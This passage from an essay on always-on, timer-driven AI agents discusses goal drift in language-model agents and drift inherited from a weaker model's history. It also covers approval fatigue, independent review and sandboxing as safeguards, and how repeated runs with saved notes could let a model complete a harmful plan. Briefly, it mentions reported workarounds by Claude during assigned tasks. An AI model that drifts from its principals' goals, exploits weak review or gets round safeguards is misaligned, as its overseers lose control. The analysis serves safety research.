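A chatbot's goal ends when it finishes its answer, so a misunderstanding can spoil that answer but usually won't keep doing damage long afterward. An always-on agent has a persistent goal, so its safety depends on whether it keeps to that goal and whether the goal stays appropriate.

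Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, tested whether agents keep to a goal in a simulated stock-trading job. The opening instructions gave each agent a goal, and the environment then pushed it toward a competing one. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some extent. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to copy earlier patterns as the text got longer. Pihlakas and Kuriakose's small models likewise went wrong only after a good start.

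A test of 100,000 tokens is long, but an agent that runs every half hour and reads 2,000 to 5,000 tokens per run would reach that length in 10 to 25 hours. OpenClaw's stored message repeats the main instruction on every run, which should help keep the agent from forgetting it. The repetition may do less to keep the agent from imitating its own earlier behavior, because a shared session also fills up with examples of that behavior.

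*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) repeated the trading test with newer models and found them largely robust, even under deliberate pressure. But the same models often drifted when given the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted. GPT-5.1 was the only model tested that consistently resisted this. This matters for timers because OpenClaw's documentation suggests running heartbeats on a cheaper model. In a shared session, the stronger model that answers the user would then read a history partly written by the weaker one.

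An agent that never drifts from its goal can also cause trouble. One of OpenAI's examples is a dot that watches for apartments within the user's budget. If the user signs a lease and forgets to tell it, a dot that never drifts will keep searching. This is harmless if it only reads listings, but a nuisance to landlords if it is allowed to book viewings. Since the goal won't lapse by itself, it is sensible to give it an expiry date, after which the agent has to ask whether the goal still stands. Drexler's time-limited services include this feature.

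### What the agent may do by itself

A chatbot that can only produce text needs a person to carry out anything it suggests. This protects people even if the model is mistaken or has bad aims, though it can't stop the model from persuading someone to act. Always-on agents can keep much of this protection, because developers can decide separately how often an agent runs and what it may do. An always-on agent doing read-only research at night can do less harm than a coding agent that waits for a programmer's prompt and then works with full access to a company's servers.

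Waiting for a prompt also offered no protection against the workarounds that Anthropic reported in October 2026, because Claude was already working on tasks that people had given it.

Dots rely on two kinds of check before an action: a person's approval and a separate review. Suppose the review has a 90 per cent chance of stopping each harmful act, independently of the others. On the invented figures used earlier, the yearly chance of harm from a half-hour timer would fall from 83 per cent to 16 per cent, slightly less than the chance from five unreviewed prompts a day. The benefit would be much smaller if the reviewer were a model similar to the agent, because it would tend to make the same mistakes.

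Approval by a person is more independent, but people tire of it. Someone who gets a request every half hour, nearly always for something sensible, will probably stop reading the requests carefully. Branwen's argument about competition is a further reason for worry, since every approval slows the product down. Developers can make approvals more useful by requiring them only for acts that are hard to undo, such as making a payment, deleting a file or sending a home address to a stranger.

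When OpenAI runs persistent agents of the OpenClaw type itself, it also confines them to a sandbox, reviews their actions automatically, gives each agent its own identity, and records what they do. A separate identity makes it possible to tell an agent's actions from its owner's, which Amazon complained it couldn't do with Muse. None of these measures depends on the agent being reactive.

### METR's reasons for judging the risk low

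If waiting for prompts were an important safeguard, we would expect assessments of current risk to mention it. In October 2026 METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, published a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, though it was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. It based this judgement mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on safeguards or alignment training, so waiting for prompts was not the main reason for it.

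Limited capability provides only temporary safety, and always-on use could weaken it. A model that is very unlikely to carry out a complicated harmful plan in one run might do better with thousands of attempts and a file for recording its progress. Tests that start a model once, with an empty memory, would not detect this. To measure the effect, evaluators would need to give the same model the same harmful opportunity in a single run and in repeated runs on a timer, with its notes kept between runs.
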